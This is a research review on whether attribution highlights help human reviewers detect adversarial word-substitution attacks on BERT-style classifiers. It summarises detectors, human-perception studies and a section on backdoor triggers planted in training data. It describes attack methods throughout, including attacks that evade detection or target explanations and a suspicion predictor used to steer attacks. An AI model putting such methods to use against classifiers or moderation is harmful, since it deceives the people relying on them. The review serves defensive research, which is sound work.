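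The large language models look much better, but they are 50 to 600 times larger than BERT and RoBERTa and also differ in design. As Zhang and colleagues acknowledge, the comparison can't separate the effect of size from that of design. The result may also reflect how the procedure breaks ties. If a model is so certain that removing any single word leaves its confidence unchanged, all the words tie for first place, and the procedure picks the leftmost. The "top word" would then stay the same even though it matters no more than the others. Looking only at cases with an unchanged label doesn't rule this out.

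How often the top word changed depended heavily on the type of edit. For BERT and RoBERTa, deleting words changed it in 83% of cases and shuffling them in 69%, while synonyms and back-translation changed it in only about 3%. Some of the changes from deletion are unavoidable, since deleting up to a fifth of the words will sometimes delete the top word itself. The low rate for synonyms may not carry over to word-substitution attacks, which also use synonyms. The synonyms tested here were random and almost never changed the label, whereas an attacker keeps searching until one does.

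Stability doesn't establish faithfulness either, because a model's explanations can be stable and consistently misleading, as Zhang and colleagues point out. In the toy example, "slow" would stay the top word through any number of harmless edits to the altered review.

Random edits also understate what a determined attacker can do. Ivankay, Rigotti and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating the Adversarial Robustness of Attributions in Text with Transformers*, found across several text classifiers that small, hard-to-notice edits can change the word scores substantially while the label stays correct. An attacker can therefore target the explanation as well as the classifier, so a reviewer can't assume that text with ordinary-looking highlights hasn't been tampered with.

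## Benchmarks of whether high scores fall on the altered words

Researchers who create altered texts with attack software know which words the software changed, so they can check whether the highest scores fall on those words. In the published benchmarks, altered words tend to score higher than untouched ones. But a text has far more untouched words, so a display based on the scores would usually highlight several of them for every altered word.

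### False highlights

Sabir and colleagues compared four ways of finding the altered words in a text. The attacks targeted BERT and RoBERTa classifiers on film reviews (IMDB), single sentences from film reviews (SST-2), reviews of businesses (Yelp) and news stories sorted by topic (AG News). They scored each method by balanced accuracy, which averages the percentage of altered words it flags and the percentage of unaltered words it leaves unflagged, so guessing scores 50%.

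| Method | What makes a word suspicious | Range over eight tests | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation score | Strong influence on the classifier's decision | 59.1–70.3% | 65.0% |
| Replacement score | A large drop in confidence when the word is masked | 53.0–66.4% | 62.1% |
| Frequency score | Unusual frequency compared with clean texts | 61.5–70.9% | 66.1% |
| EDIT | All of the above, plus grammar, label changes and a separate word-importance model | 68.2–75.7% | 71.2% |

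Explanation scores alone did no better on average than word frequency, which doesn't depend on the classifier. On AG News with BERT, frequency reached 70.9%, close to the full EDIT method's 73.4%, while explanation scores reached 64.0%. A display that marked rare words might therefore find altered words about as well as one that marked influential words.

On IMDB with BERT, explanation scores flagged 29.3% of the untouched words and missed 49.6% of the altered ones. In a 100-word review with 10 altered words, a display based on these scores would highlight about 5 of the altered words and leave the other 5 unmarked. It would also highlight about 26 of the 90 untouched words, so only about one highlight in six would be correct. This is still better than chance, since highlighting 31 words at random would find about 3 altered words.

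The next table repeats the calculation for two other tests, again assuming 10 altered words in 100.

| Test | Explanation scores: false highlights | Explanation scores: true highlights | EDIT: false highlights | EDIT: true highlights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, BERT | 26 | 5 | 24 | 6 |
| AG News, BERT | 35 | 7 | 11 | 6 |
| Yelp, RoBERTa | 28 | 7 | 15 | 7 |

It is reasonable to assume that ten words in 100 are altered on IMDB. The precision figures that Sabir and colleagues report imply a share of about 12% there and about 22% on AG News. A careful attacker may change far fewer words. In the MIT group's study, most altered sentences differed from the original by one word. If only one word in 100 is altered, the IMDB error rates give 29 false highlights and about an even chance of highlighting the altered word.

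All these counts depend on the threshold, the score above which a word is treated as suspicious. A higher threshold would give fewer false highlights but miss more altered words. Sabir and colleagues also report the AUC, which doesn't need a threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen altered word scores higher than a randomly chosen untouched one. The AUC for explanation scores was 65% on IMDB with BERT, and between 62% and 77% across the eight tests. EDIT's AUC was between 74% and 83%. The AUC is probably the better guide to displays with graded colours, where the reviewer compares darker words with lighter ones.

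The benchmark also counts every highlight on an unaltered word as an equally serious mistake. A reader might dismiss a highlight on "awful" in an angry review at a glance, but take longer over one on "service". The comparison involved no human participants, so it doesn't show how much the false highlights would hinder a reviewer.

Subtle attacks, where a reviewer would presumably need the most help, were the hardest to trace. Sabir and colleagues trained EDIT's word finder on three kinds of attack, then tested it on others. Its median accuracy was 71.4% on TextFooler and 72.8% on TextBugger, but only 56.1% on a version of TextFooler adjusted to make less noticeable changes. It also did poorly (62.9%) on BAE, an attack that uses a language model to choose words that fit the context, even though BAE was in its training data.

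### Which scores rank altered words highest

The explanation scores in that comparison probably came from EDIT's attention maps, which weight attention by gradients. Other scores may work better. Tuck and Verma compared plain gradients, gradient-weighted attention (Grad-SAM), attention rollout and random selection in their detector, Guided Perturbation Sensitivity (GPS). Attention rollout multiplies the attention tables of successive layers to trace how much each word feeds into the final layer.

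GPS masks the 20 highest-scoring words one at a time and measures how far the classifier's representation of the text moves. That representation, $\mathbf{e}$, is the average of the words' final-layer representations. If masking word $k$ changes it to $\tilde{\mathbf{e}}_k$, the word's sensitivity is

$$s_k = 1 - \frac{\mathbf{e}\cdot\tilde{\mathbf{e}}_k}{\lVert\mathbf{e}\rVert_2\,\lVert\tilde{\mathbf{e}}_k\rVert_2}.$$

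A small neural network then reads the scores and sensitivities in the order of the words and labels the text as altered or clean.

To choose the 20 words, GPS first has to rank them, which produces a list much like the results page of a search engine. Tuck and Verma graded the lists with a measure from search research, normalised discounted cumulative gain (NDCG), which gives more credit for an altered word near the top. Let $r_i$ be 1 if the word in place $i$ is altered and 0 otherwise, and let $m$ be the number of altered words in the text. In its usual form for yes-or-no relevance, the measure for the first $k$ places is

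$$\text{NDCG@}k = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{k} r_i/\log_2(i+1)}{\sum_{i=1}^{\min(k,m)} 1/\log_2(i+1)}.$$

The denominator is the highest total any ranking could achieve, so a perfect ranking scores 1. If a text has only one altered word, ranking it first scores 1, second 0.63, third 0.5 and tenth 0.29.

Plain gradients ranked the altered words best. On word-level attacks, both plain and integrated gradients beat random selection and did noticeably better than attention rollout, though rollout was sometimes competitive on misspellings. On AG News texts altered by TextFooler, with RoBERTa as the classifier, plain gradients had an NDCG@20 above 0.7, while integrated gradients reached only about 0.64 despite using many more passes through the classifier.

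Tuck and Verma also counted how many of the altered words were among the 20 highest-scoring words. On Yelp reviews with RoBERTa, the top 20 by gradients included more than 80% of the altered words when the attack had changed one to six words. With attention rollout, the share fell below 40% on the most heavily altered texts, and random selection showed a similar decline. Some decline is unavoidable, since the top 20 can include at most half of the altered words when an attack changes 40.

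Plain gradients found 80% of the altered words, compared with 50% in the IMDB example, and may well be the better choice for a highlight. But the 80% figure does not count the untouched words that are also in the list. If an attacker changed three words and all 20 words in the list are highlighted, a reviewer would see two or three true highlights and 17 or 18 false ones. The figure also depends on the length of the text. AG News items average only 38 words, so 20 words chosen at random would already include about half of the altered ones.

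Better rankings of the altered words went with more accurate detection for some attacks and datasets but not others. Across the datasets and models that Tuck and Verma tested, the rank correlation between NDCG@20 and detection accuracy was 0.66 for BERT-Attack, 0.52 for TextFooler and −0.10 for DeepWordBug, which misspells words. By dataset, the correlation was 0.90 on AG News, 0.72 on Yelp and 0.26 on IMDB, which has the longest texts of the three. The correlations for DeepWordBug and IMDB were indistinguishable from zero.

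Each of these correlations comes from only 24 results, produced by the same four selection methods in different settings. Much of the correlation could arise because gradients did well at both tasks and random selection did badly at both. The experiment with integrated gradients is a useful check because the detector improved while locating the altered words hardly did. Going from 10 to 100 steps along the path raised NDCG only from 0.640 to 0.645, but it raised the detector's F1 score, which balances missed altered texts against false alarms, from 0.80 to 0.84.

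The comparison with random masking also suggests that evidence of tampering extends to the untouched words, which are usually more sensitive in altered texts than in clean ones. Altered texts moved about twice as far as clean ones whether GPS chose the words to mask by gradient or at random. A random selection contains fewer altered words, so random masking should have shown a much smaller difference if the altered words alone caused the instability.

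This fits Tuck and Verma's explanation that altered texts lie close to the boundary between two labels. An attack program typically stops as soon as the label flips, so the text ends up just across the boundary. Masking almost any word can then have a large effect. A detector can use this general instability, but a reviewer who uses it to look for the altered words will end up at words the attacker never changed.

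### Detectors that use the whole pattern of scores

Several detectors take word scores as input and classify the text as a whole. Their accuracy is often above 90%, which can make the scores look more useful to a reviewer than they are.

Huber, Kühn and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting Word-Level Adversarial Text Attacks via SHapley Additive exPlanations*, built one of the simplest detectors. They cut or padded each text to 100 words and calculated a SHAP score for every word and every possible label. The detector received these scores without the words. Its best F1 scores were 0.96 on IMDB, 0.94 on Yelp, 0.91 on AG News and 0.77 on SST-2.

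To see why this worked, Huber and colleagues mapped the AG News score lists in two dimensions, placing similar lists close together. Clean texts formed a cluster for each of the four topics, while most altered texts fell into a separate cluster, whatever their original topic. The difference involved more than high or low scores. A detector limited to a weighted sum of the scores reached an F1 of only 0.67 on AG News, compared with 0.90 for a similar detector that could combine them in more complicated ways. A reviewer who looks for the darkest words is using a much cruder rule than either detector.

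EDIT's detector uses the overall pattern of scores more explicitly. It summarises a text's scores with statistics such as their mean, variance, skewness (how lopsided they are) and entropy (how evenly the total is spread), and it also uses word frequencies. In held-out tests, Sabir and colleagues compared the spread of the scores in clean and altered texts, measuring the gap in units of the typical variation within each group. By convention, a gap of 0.8 is large. The gaps were 1.3 to 2.3 for attention maps and 1.5 to 4.1 for attention gradients, compared with at most about 0.2 between two sets of clean texts.

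Highlighting can hide this difference. Suppose three words score 0.40, 0.20 and 0.10 in one text and 0.08, 0.04 and 0.02 in another. The spread is five times as large in the first text, but the two texts will look identical if the software gives the highest-scoring word in each the darkest colour and shades the others in proportion. A fixed colour scale would show the difference, but the reviewer would still have to know what spread is normal for that classifier and that kind of text. A trained detector gets that standard from hundreds or thousands of training examples.

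EDIT's detector reached a balanced accuracy of 85.8% to 94.6% across the four datasets and two classifiers, and computing its inputs took about 0.09 seconds per text. It usually beat the other detectors that Sabir and colleagues tested, although one based on changes in the classifier's output did better on IMDB with RoBERTa, at 90.0% compared with EDIT's 87.5%. When Sabir and colleagues gave attackers full knowledge of the defence, few altered texts both fooled the classifier and escaped detection.

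The tests used roughly equal numbers of clean and altered texts, which is unlikely in a real moderation queue. EDIT wrongly flagged 8% to 17.5% of clean texts. In one of its better results, on Yelp with BERT, it flagged 94.5% of altered texts and 8% of clean ones. At those rates, if 1% of 10,000 incoming reviews were altered, EDIT would flag about 95 altered reviews and 792 clean ones. Most of the texts sent to a reviewer would then contain no altered words, and a reviewer who read the highlights in them as signs of tampering would be misled.

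Accuracy also tends to fall when other researchers test a detector under new conditions. Huber and colleagues tested their SHAP detector on an LSTM, using only one attack, PWWS. Sabir and colleagues retested it on transformers against several attacks and found lower F1 scores in seven of eight cases.

| Dataset | Huber and colleagues, LSTM | Sabir and colleagues, BERT | Sabir and colleagues, RoBERTa |
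|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 0.91 | 0.77 | 0.71 |
| IMDB | 0.96 | 0.74 | 0.62 |
| SST-2 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.71 |
| Yelp | 0.94 | 0.68 | 0.65 |

Part of the gap may arise because researchers have less reason to tune a rival's detector than their own. But Huber and colleagues had already found that their detector transferred poorly. When tested on IMDB, it had an F1 of 0.42 after training on SST-2, but 0.71 after training on Yelp.

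*TextShield* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) combines scores from plain gradients, integrated gradients and two other methods that pass information backwards from the output to the words. A separate LSTM processes each of the four sets of scores, and a final layer combines their outputs. On texts altered to fool BERT, its F1 ranged from 90% to 98%, even though the training data left out the attack used in each test. Tuck and Verma later rebuilt TextShield because they couldn't get the original code. On IMDB texts altered by TextFooler, their version classified 87% of texts correctly with RoBERTa as the target and 76% with DeBERTa, another transformer. The original version had an F1 of 96.6% with BERT as the target.

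TextShield also treats individual high-scoring words as suspects. If $R_i$ is the size of word $i$'s gradient score, the word counts as suspicious when

$$R_i > R_{\min} + \beta\,(R_{\max} - R_{\min}),$$

where $\beta$ sets how strict the rule is. The argument for this rule starts from an attacker who changes a text by following gradients. With $\mathcal{L}$ as the quantity the attacker wants to reduce and $e_i$ as the embedding of word $i$, the chain rule gives

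$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial e_i} = \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial p_y}\,\frac{\partial p_y}{\partial e_i}.$$

The first factor on the right is the same for every word, so the attack makes the largest changes to the words with the largest gradients. This gives good reason to expect an attacker to target words that score high in the *original* text. But the defence has only the altered text, where the replacement may score much lower, as "first-class" does in the restaurant example.

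TextShield replaces each suspicious word with its most common synonym and runs the classifier again. TextFooler cut BERT's accuracy on IMDB from 92.3% to 28.0%, and TextShield raised it back to 86.5%. On clean texts, TextShield lowered accuracy from 92.3% to 88.3%. This is a strong result for an automatic repair, but TextShield doesn't have to pick out the altered words precisely to achieve it. Replacing an unaltered word with a common synonym usually does little harm, so the repair can work even when many words are wrongly flagged, though a reviewer would have to take time to check each one.

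*Explainable Artificial Intelligence with Integrated Gradients for the Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (Moraliyage, Kulawardana and colleagues, 2025) also uses replacement for detection. Its method finds influential words with integrated gradients, replaces them with synonyms to make several new versions of the text, and takes a vote among the classifier's labels for those versions. If the result differs from the original label, the text is probably altered.

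An existing method replaces randomly chosen words. On SST-2, choosing the words by integrated gradients instead raised the detection score for BERT from 0.50 to 0.63 against PWWS and from 0.58 to 0.67 against TextFooler. On the longer IMDB reviews, the two methods scored almost the same, with 0.84 and 0.86 against PWWS and 0.90 each against TextFooler. Random replacement left the classifier slightly more accurate in all nine IMDB comparisons on word-level attacks. Knowing which words are influential can help a detector, but on long texts a few random changes often reveal an unstable label just as well.

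### Planted triggers

Word scores work much better against backdoor attacks, in which the attacker tampers with the classifier's training. The attacker adds a rare string such as "cf" or "mn", called the trigger, to some of the training texts and gives them all the label they want. The classifier learns to associate the trigger with that label. It still classifies ordinary texts normally, but anyone who knows the trigger can force the label by adding the trigger to a text.

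Das, Chen and Bhuyan (2025), in *Unmasking Backdoors*, found that triggers dominate both attention and gradients in such classifiers. Their defence gives each word the score

$$s_k = (a_k - \bar{a})\,\frac{g_k}{\bar{g}},$$

where $a_k$ is the total attention that word $k$ receives, averaged over all heads and layers, $g_k$ is the length of its gradient, and $\bar{a}$ and $\bar{g}$ are the averages over the text. The highest word score becomes the anomaly score of the whole text. If it is above a threshold set on clean texts, the software garbles the most suspicious words by inserting or replacing one or two characters, so that they no longer match the trigger, and then runs the classifier again.

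With BERT, this reduced the success rate of the attacks to zero in all nine combinations of three attacks and three datasets. Retraining the classifier on clean data, a common alternative, left success rates of 82% to 100%. Das and colleagues don't report how often the highest-scoring word was the trigger. But garbling the wrong word would normally leave the trigger working, so the trigger must have scored highest almost every time. This was true even for an attack that uses word substitutions as triggers, which are harder to spot than a stray "mn".

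The defence worked less well on ALBERT, a smaller relative of BERT. Word-substitution triggers still succeeded 20% of the time on SST-2, and accuracy on clean texts fell to 81.5%, compared with 92.4% under two other defences. Das and colleagues had set the threshold for this model at the 65th percentile of clean texts, so the defence would treat about a third of them as suspicious.

The restaurant example shows why a trigger stands out more than an ordinary altered word. "Excellent chips, slow service" had a total of +0.5. A trigger has to work in any text, including one full of praise, so training gives it an overwhelming weight, say −10. Adding it brings the total to −9.5, and no other word has a score nearly as large. Someone attacking a normally trained classifier can use only the weights it already has, and needs only to push the total just below zero. A small change in score can be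 enough to do this, so the altered word may not stand out.

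## Experiments on what people notice in altered text without explanations

Some altered words are obvious to anyone who reads English, such as "porcelain" where a reviewer would expect "China". Highlights can only help where readers fall short without them. Experiments on unaided readers measure three abilities: giving a text its right label, suspecting that someone has altered it, and finding the altered words. People can be good at one of these and poor at the others.

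The largest experiment, reported in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2023), tested all three. It ran nine word-substitution attacks on classifiers for film and business reviews, then showed the results to 378 adults. Each participant read five altered and five untouched texts, none longer than 50 words. They labelled each text positive or negative and said whether a person had written it or a computer had altered it. Anyone who answered "computer-altered" then marked the words they suspected. Next, participants saw four more altered texts, were told exactly how many words the attack had changed in each, and marked that many. Finally, they compared those four texts with the originals.

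| Attack | Readers gave the original label | Readers suspected alteration | Altered words found when readers knew how many |
|---|---|---|---|
| BAE | 55.4% | 50.6% | 45.3% |
| BERT-Attack | 71.1% | 63.9% | 44.3% |
| CLARE | 55.4% | 55.9% | 39.4% |
| FGA | 84.2% | 46.5% | 46.3% |
| IGA | 87.5% | 59.1% | 57.8% |
| Kuleshov | 86.8% | 63.9% | 65.9% |
| PSO | 63.5% | 68.5% | 54.7% |
| PWWS | 74.8% | 65.5% | 63.7% |
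| TextFooler | 85.9% | 61.5% | 54.7% |
| All attacks | 71.9% | 60.3% | 52.4% |
| Untouched texts | 88.8% | 21.4% | – |

CLARE, BAE and BERT-Attack take their replacement words from a language model and make whichever swap looks best at each step. FGA, IGA and PSO generate many versions of a text and keep the most successful ones.

### Giving the right label

Readers gave the original label to 88.8% of the untouched texts and 71.9% of the altered ones. Most of this gap comes from a few attacks. For FGA, IGA, Kuleshov and TextFooler, the difference from untouched texts wasn't statistically significant. For BAE and CLARE, readers did little better than chance, probably because the swaps had changed the meaning or made it unclear. Across all nine attacks, participants who saw both versions rated how well the meaning was preserved at 2.11 on a scale from 1 ("no") to 4 ("yes").

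Li and colleagues had earlier found almost no difference in how accurately people label altered and unaltered texts. They asked 297 crowd workers to label film reviews and Wikipedia comments, half of which TextBugger had altered. The workers gave the original label to 94.9% of the altered texts and 95.5% of the unaltered ones, and nearly all the errors were on a few ambiguous texts. TextBugger relies mainly on misspellings, which seldom change what a sentence means, so this result doesn't conflict with the lower figures for some word-level attacks.

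Highlights can do little to make people's labels more accurate. When an attack preserves the text's meaning, as intended, people already label the altered text about as accurately as unaltered text. A moderator who recognises a disguised insult can remove it without knowing which word fooled the classifier. When an attack changes the meaning, highlighting the new word doesn't show the reader the original one. Highlights might still make labelling faster.

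### Suspecting that a text has been altered

In the experiment by Dyrmishi and colleagues, readers suspected 60.3% of altered texts and 21.4% of unaltered ones, a balanced accuracy of about 69%. Sabir and colleagues' detector reached 86% to 95% on its own test texts. The comparison is rough because the texts differ, but the gap is large. At the readers' rates, if 100 of 10,000 incoming texts were altered, people would suspect about 60 of the altered texts and 2,120 of the unaltered ones.

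Participants were much more likely to suspect an altered text when its meaning was unclear to them. They thought a computer had altered 86.8% of the altered texts they found least clear, but only 25.5% of those they found very clear. Most readers will therefore miss an attack that keeps the text easy to read.

*Graded Suspiciousness of Adversarial Texts to Humans* (Tonni, Faustini and Dras, 2025) replaced the yes-or-no question with a scale from 1 (very confident that a person wrote the text with no computer alteration) to 5 (very confident that a computer altered it). Crowd workers rated 603 short film reviews and four altered versions of each. Three versions came from word-level attacks (TextFooler, BAE and FGA's forerunner, Alzantot) and one from Pruthi, which adds typing errors.

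The original reviews had an average score of 2.05 and the altered ones 2.42. BAE (2.68) and Pruthi (2.55) raised the most suspicion. TextFooler (2.24) and Alzantot (2.23) did not differ significantly from the originals. Raters gave a score of 4 or 5 to 27% of altered reviews and 17% of originals.

To compare these scores with the yes-or-no answers from the earlier experiment, Tonni and colleagues also counted every score above 1 as suspicion. By this measure, raters suspected 71% of altered texts, closer to the earlier 60.3%, but they also suspected 61% of the originals, compared with 21.4% earlier. The gap between altered and original texts was 10 percentage points with either cut-off, against 39 points in the earlier experiment. These overall rates also can't show whether the people who gave higher suspicion scores were better at pointing out the changes.

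The two experiments' results probably differ so much because the attacks changed different numbers of words. Dyrmishi and colleagues deliberately included texts with up to 40% of their words replaced. The attack had changed more than a fifth of the words in about 63% of the altered texts that participants judged for suspicion. Suspicion rose with the share of changed words, so a reviewer will probably do worse than the 60% figure suggests when only one word has been swapped.

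Warning raters doesn't seem to help them tell altered texts from originals. In a smaller follow-up survey, Tonni and colleagues told raters that most of the texts were altered. The average score rose to 2.64 for altered texts and 2.42 for originals, so the gap between them shrank from 0.37 to 0.22. Raters became more suspicious of both. Highlights could have the same effect if reviewers treat any coloured word as a sign of tampering.

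People could be better at noticing altered text, but a detector's verdict helps with this more directly than a highlight does. The reviewer still has to decide whether a flag is a false alarm, and finding an altered word would help.

### Finding the altered words

Readers in the TextBugger experiment labelled about 95% of altered texts correctly, yet they found only 30.1% of the changes and 38.0% of the mistakes already in the texts before the attack. Inserted spaces were the easiest changes to spot, followed by look-alike characters, though readers mostly noticed "0" in place of "o" and rarely "1" in place of "l". Word swaps were the hardest. Because the instructions were to look for "suspicious words or inappropriate expression", some readers of abusive comments may have marked rude words instead of altered ones.

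In the study by Dyrmishi and colleagues, participants found 45.3% of the altered words in the texts they judged to be computer-altered. This figure excludes the altered texts they took for untouched, where they could not mark any words. If those texts count as complete misses, and the two groups of texts had similar numbers of changes, participants found about 27% of all altered words. In the texts they suspected, native speakers found 48.4% of the altered words, only slightly more than the 42.7% found by people with limited English.

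Knowing how many words to look for raised the share of changed words that participants found to 52.4%. They marked exactly as many words as the attack had changed, so the other 47.6% of their marks were on unchanged words. The attacks had changed about 23% of the words in an average text, so random marking would have found about 23% of the changed words.

Readers found 52% of the altered words and wrongly marked about 14% of the untouched ones, which gives a balanced accuracy of about 69%, the measure Sabir and colleagues used for word scores. In their benchmark, explanation scores averaged 65% and the full EDIT method 71%. The texts and attacks differed, and the readers had the advantage of knowing the number of changes. Still, on short and heavily altered texts, a highlight may be no more accurate than the reader's own judgement.

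The highlight could still help if it marked words that readers miss. This is plausible because readers notice words that sound wrong, while word scores are based on how words affect the classifier. No experiment seems to have measured how much these two sets of words overlap.

Reviewers could benefit much more from help with long texts. *Breaking the Reviewer* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studied attacks on language models that review scientific papers, and tested whether people would notice the changes. The 31 participants were master's and PhD students who knew the field. They first tried to pick the altered paper from a pair, where guessing would be right half the time. They then tried to find the altered paragraph in a single paper, knowing that it was altered and by what kind of attack.

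| Attack | What it changes | Picked the altered paper | Found the altered paragraph |
|---|---|---|---|
| PuncAttack | Adds punctuation inside words | 88% | 69% |
| DeepWordBug | Misspells words | 62% | 96% |
| StyleAdv | Rewrites sentences in another style | 73% | 21% |
| TextFooler | Swaps words | 63% | 26% |
| BERT-Attack | Swaps words | 50% | 8% |

The students could also answer that they couldn't tell, and they did so in 72% of their answers for BERT-Attack's pairs. The accuracy figures appear to exclude those answers, so even the students who made a choice did no better than chance.

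The misspellings were hard to notice in passing but easy to find once the students knew to look. A warning that the text contains misspellings, or an ordinary spellchecker, might be all a reviewer needs to find them. Word swaps remained hard to find even with a warning. In one example from Lin and colleagues, TextFooler changed "the model" to "the paragon", which an attentive reader could catch. BERT-Attack changed "implicit relation discovery" to "explicit relation discovery", which reads naturally but means the opposite.

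Highlights could therefore help most with finding word swaps in long texts. Word scores have not yet been shown to work well for this, given their many false highlights and EDIT's poor results on subtle attacks. The students' results are also tentative, because few students took part and they looked for a paragraph rather than a word. A reviewer who has to find the exact word would presumably do worse.

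### Clumsy attacks

Many published attacks produce awkward text, so experiments that use them may overstate what reviewers would catch from a more careful attacker. In *Some Odd Adversarial Perturbations and the Notion of Adversarial Closeness* (2025), Tonni, Faustini and Dras examined 1,800 customer reviews altered by TextFooler. They found the wrong form of a word in 598 of them, a changed name in 100 and a foreign word in 22. "The US and China" became "the US and porcelain", and a customer's "bill" became "lois", French for "laws".

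Attackers can easily avoid such mistakes. Tonni and colleagues took the 449 texts that raters had judged least like their originals and ran the attack again with rules against all three kinds of error. Raters judged 247 of the new versions closer to the original. Some of this improvement is probably an illusion, because the 449 texts were chosen for their bad ratings and raters often disagreed with each other. A second rating would have been better for some texts even if nothing had changed. The raters also saw the original next to the altered version, which a reviewer normally can't do.

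An attacker can also try to make altered text less suspicious to readers. Tonni and colleagues trained regression models to predict how suspicious people would find a text. Their best predictor had a correlation of 0.515 with the human scores, so it accounts for about a quarter of the variation. Standard measures of how many words a text shares with its original had correlations of only about −0.06. When the researchers used predicted suspicion to steer an attack, people preferred the resulting text in 18 of 23 pairs. The sample is small, but the predictor was apparently useful to an attacker despite being imperfect.

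The awkwardness may come partly from the restriction to single-word swaps. In *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification*, Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) asked 43 people to fool a film review classifier by swapping words, guided by the classifier's confidence and coloured word scores. Other people then rated the results. Among texts that fooled the classifier and kept their sentiment, the human swaps were not significantly more or less natural than those of four attack programs. The human attackers preserved the sentiment less often, in 58% of their successful texts compared with 82% to 93% for the programs.

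But these texts weren't very awkward. The successful attacks changed only 4% to 8% of the words on average, and naturalness fell by no more than 0.7 points on a five-point scale. Naturalness tended to be lower in texts with more substitutions (a correlation of −0.31). In one review, an attack replaced "dullest" with "deepest" in "one of the dullest movies I've ever seen". Raters gave the altered review 4.3 for naturalness, against 4.5 for the original, and still recognised it as very negative. The objection therefore largely holds for the figures from heavily altered texts. Readers will probably catch fewer changes when the attacker makes only a few.

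Attacks that use language models may be even harder for unaided readers to notice. *Q-FAKER* (2025) describes one whose output human raters found more natural than that of earlier attacks, though the attack's developers ran the evaluation. In *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models* (2026), 349 people judged how realistically personal statements and rewrites of them followed from short summaries of the originals. Rewrites by people scored lower than the original statements, while rewrites by language models did not. These rewrites paraphrase the statement instead of swapping single words.

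## Experiments on how people read and use highlighted words

Unaided readers often miss word swaps, especially in long texts. Highlights can help only if people read them correctly, and they would help more if people also learned from them which words influence the classifier. In experiments, people read a word's shade roughly as intended, though irrelevant features such as the word's length distorted their judgement. They learned much less about how the classifier would behave on other texts, except when they also saw a list of its most influential words.

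### How important a shaded word looks

In *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022) showed 50 crowd workers 150 short sentences from English customer reviews, with the words shaded in red. The workers rated how important one word in each sentence had been to a supposed sentiment classifier, on a scale from 1 to 7. The shades were in fact random, so any pattern in the ratings that didn't follow the shade had to come from the readers.

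The researchers then fitted a statistical model to separate the effect of shade from the effects of other features. Shade had by far the strongest effect, and darker words nearly always got higher ratings. At the same shade, ratings rose with word length up to about eight letters and then fell. Words in longer sentences got lower ratings. Ratings also rose gradually over the session and were still rising after 150 sentences. Strongly positive or negative words got higher ratings than mild ones, which suggests that the ratings partly reflected people's own views of what matters in a review.

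Schuff and colleagues present most of these distortions as curves, which are hard to summarise in one number. As a rough guide, the test statistic was 729 for the shade and below 5 for every other feature. A repeat of the experiment with 25 German speakers and a supposed fact-checking program gives clearer figures. Dividing the model's estimates by the average distance between neighbouring ratings converts them to points on the seven-point scale. By this measure, a word entirely in capitals got about 1.1 points more than a lower-case word of the same shade, although this estimate is very uncertain. A capital first letter added about a quarter of a point, and numbers such as "one" got 0.8 points more than punctuation marks.

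These distortions could matter when two words have similar scores. TextFooler once changed a customer's "bill" to "lois". If "lois" and "customer" had the same shade, a reviewer would probably think "customer" was more important because it is longer. A reviewer could also dismiss an altered word because it looks harmless. One worker gave a red full stop only a 3, commenting that they couldn't see why a full stop would be important.

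Schuff and colleagues tested two corrections in a third experiment, this time with real scores from integrated gradients. Sixty people each rated 50 sentences with ordinary shading, 50 with bars and 50 with adjusted shading. With ordinary shading, word length again distorted the ratings, but sentence length and repeated exposure had no significant effect.

The bars had the same width for every word, and only their height showed the score. This removed the effect of word length and lowered ratings overall by about 0.4 points, which is harmless if a reviewer only compares words with each other. Some distortions remained, including a small effect of the word's position in the sentence.

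The adjusted shading used the statistical model from the first experiment. Let $u(s, \mathbf{x})$ be the importance that people are predicted to see in a word with score $s$ and features $\mathbf{x}$, such as its length and the length of its sentence. The predicted bias is

$$b = u(s', \mathbf{x}) - u(s, \mathbf{x}_{\text{ref}}),$$

where $s'$ is the score that sets the displayed shade and $\mathbf{x}_{\text{ref}}$ describes a neutral reference word. If $b$ is positive, the software makes the word a little lighter, and if it is negative, a little darker. It goes through the sentence many times, because changing one word's shade also changes how the others compare with it.

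With this adjustment, ratings no longer drifted over the session, but the drift hadn't been significant with ordinary shading in this experiment either. The adjusted shading also distorted the effect of word length in a new way, made ratings depend on sentence length and sentiment, and raised them by about 0.7 points. Bars look like the better choice. However, the sentences in the first experiment had at most 11 words and punctuation marks, and the third experiment drew on the same pool, so these results don't show how well people would cope with bars in a 300-word review.

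A word's neighbours can also change how important it looks. In *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations*, Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues (2023) tested whether highlighting "New" in a dark shade makes "York" look more important. They used 150 Wikipedia sentences, highlighted according to random scores for 64 participants and SHAP scores for another 36. With random scores, when two adjacent words formed a phrase and the second had a medium shade, a darker first word raised the second word's importance rating and a lighter one lowered it. Neighbours outside the phrase had the opposite effect, so a dark neighbour made the word look less important by contrast.

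With SHAP scores, the clearest effect came from the right neighbour instead of the left. The direction of a given neighbour's effect is therefore hard to predict, and these effects were again much weaker than that of the shade itself. Jacovi and colleagues also found the effects of word length and repeated exposure, but not that of sentence length.

I expect these distortions to be a smaller problem for reviewers than false highlights, because a reviewer has to decide which words to look at and doesn't need to estimate a score for each. The distortions could reverse the order of two similarly shaded words, but they are unlikely to hide a word that is much darker than the rest.

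### Predicting the classifier's answer

Many researchers measure simulatability to test whether explanations help people understand a classifier. Simulatability is how well a person can predict the classifier's outputs, including the wrong ones, after seeing its explanations.

In an early experiment, Nguyen (2018), in *Comparing Automatic and Human Evaluation of Local Explanations for Text Classification*, asked crowd workers to read film reviews and newsgroup posts with 10 or 20 highlighted words and guess the label a small neural network had assigned. More than 400 people worked on each dataset. On film reviews, they guessed correctly 52% of the time when the highlighted words were random and 87% of the time when leave-one-out masking chose them. On posts about Christianity and atheism, the figures were 62% and 74%.

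The reviews that the classifier got wrong are the most informative, because people who judge the review for themselves will guess the classifier's label wrongly. When the classifier had labelled a positive review negative, people predicted this 36% of the time with 10 random words and 78% of the time with 10 words from leave-one-out masking. People clearly learned something about the classifier from the highlights that they couldn't get from the text.

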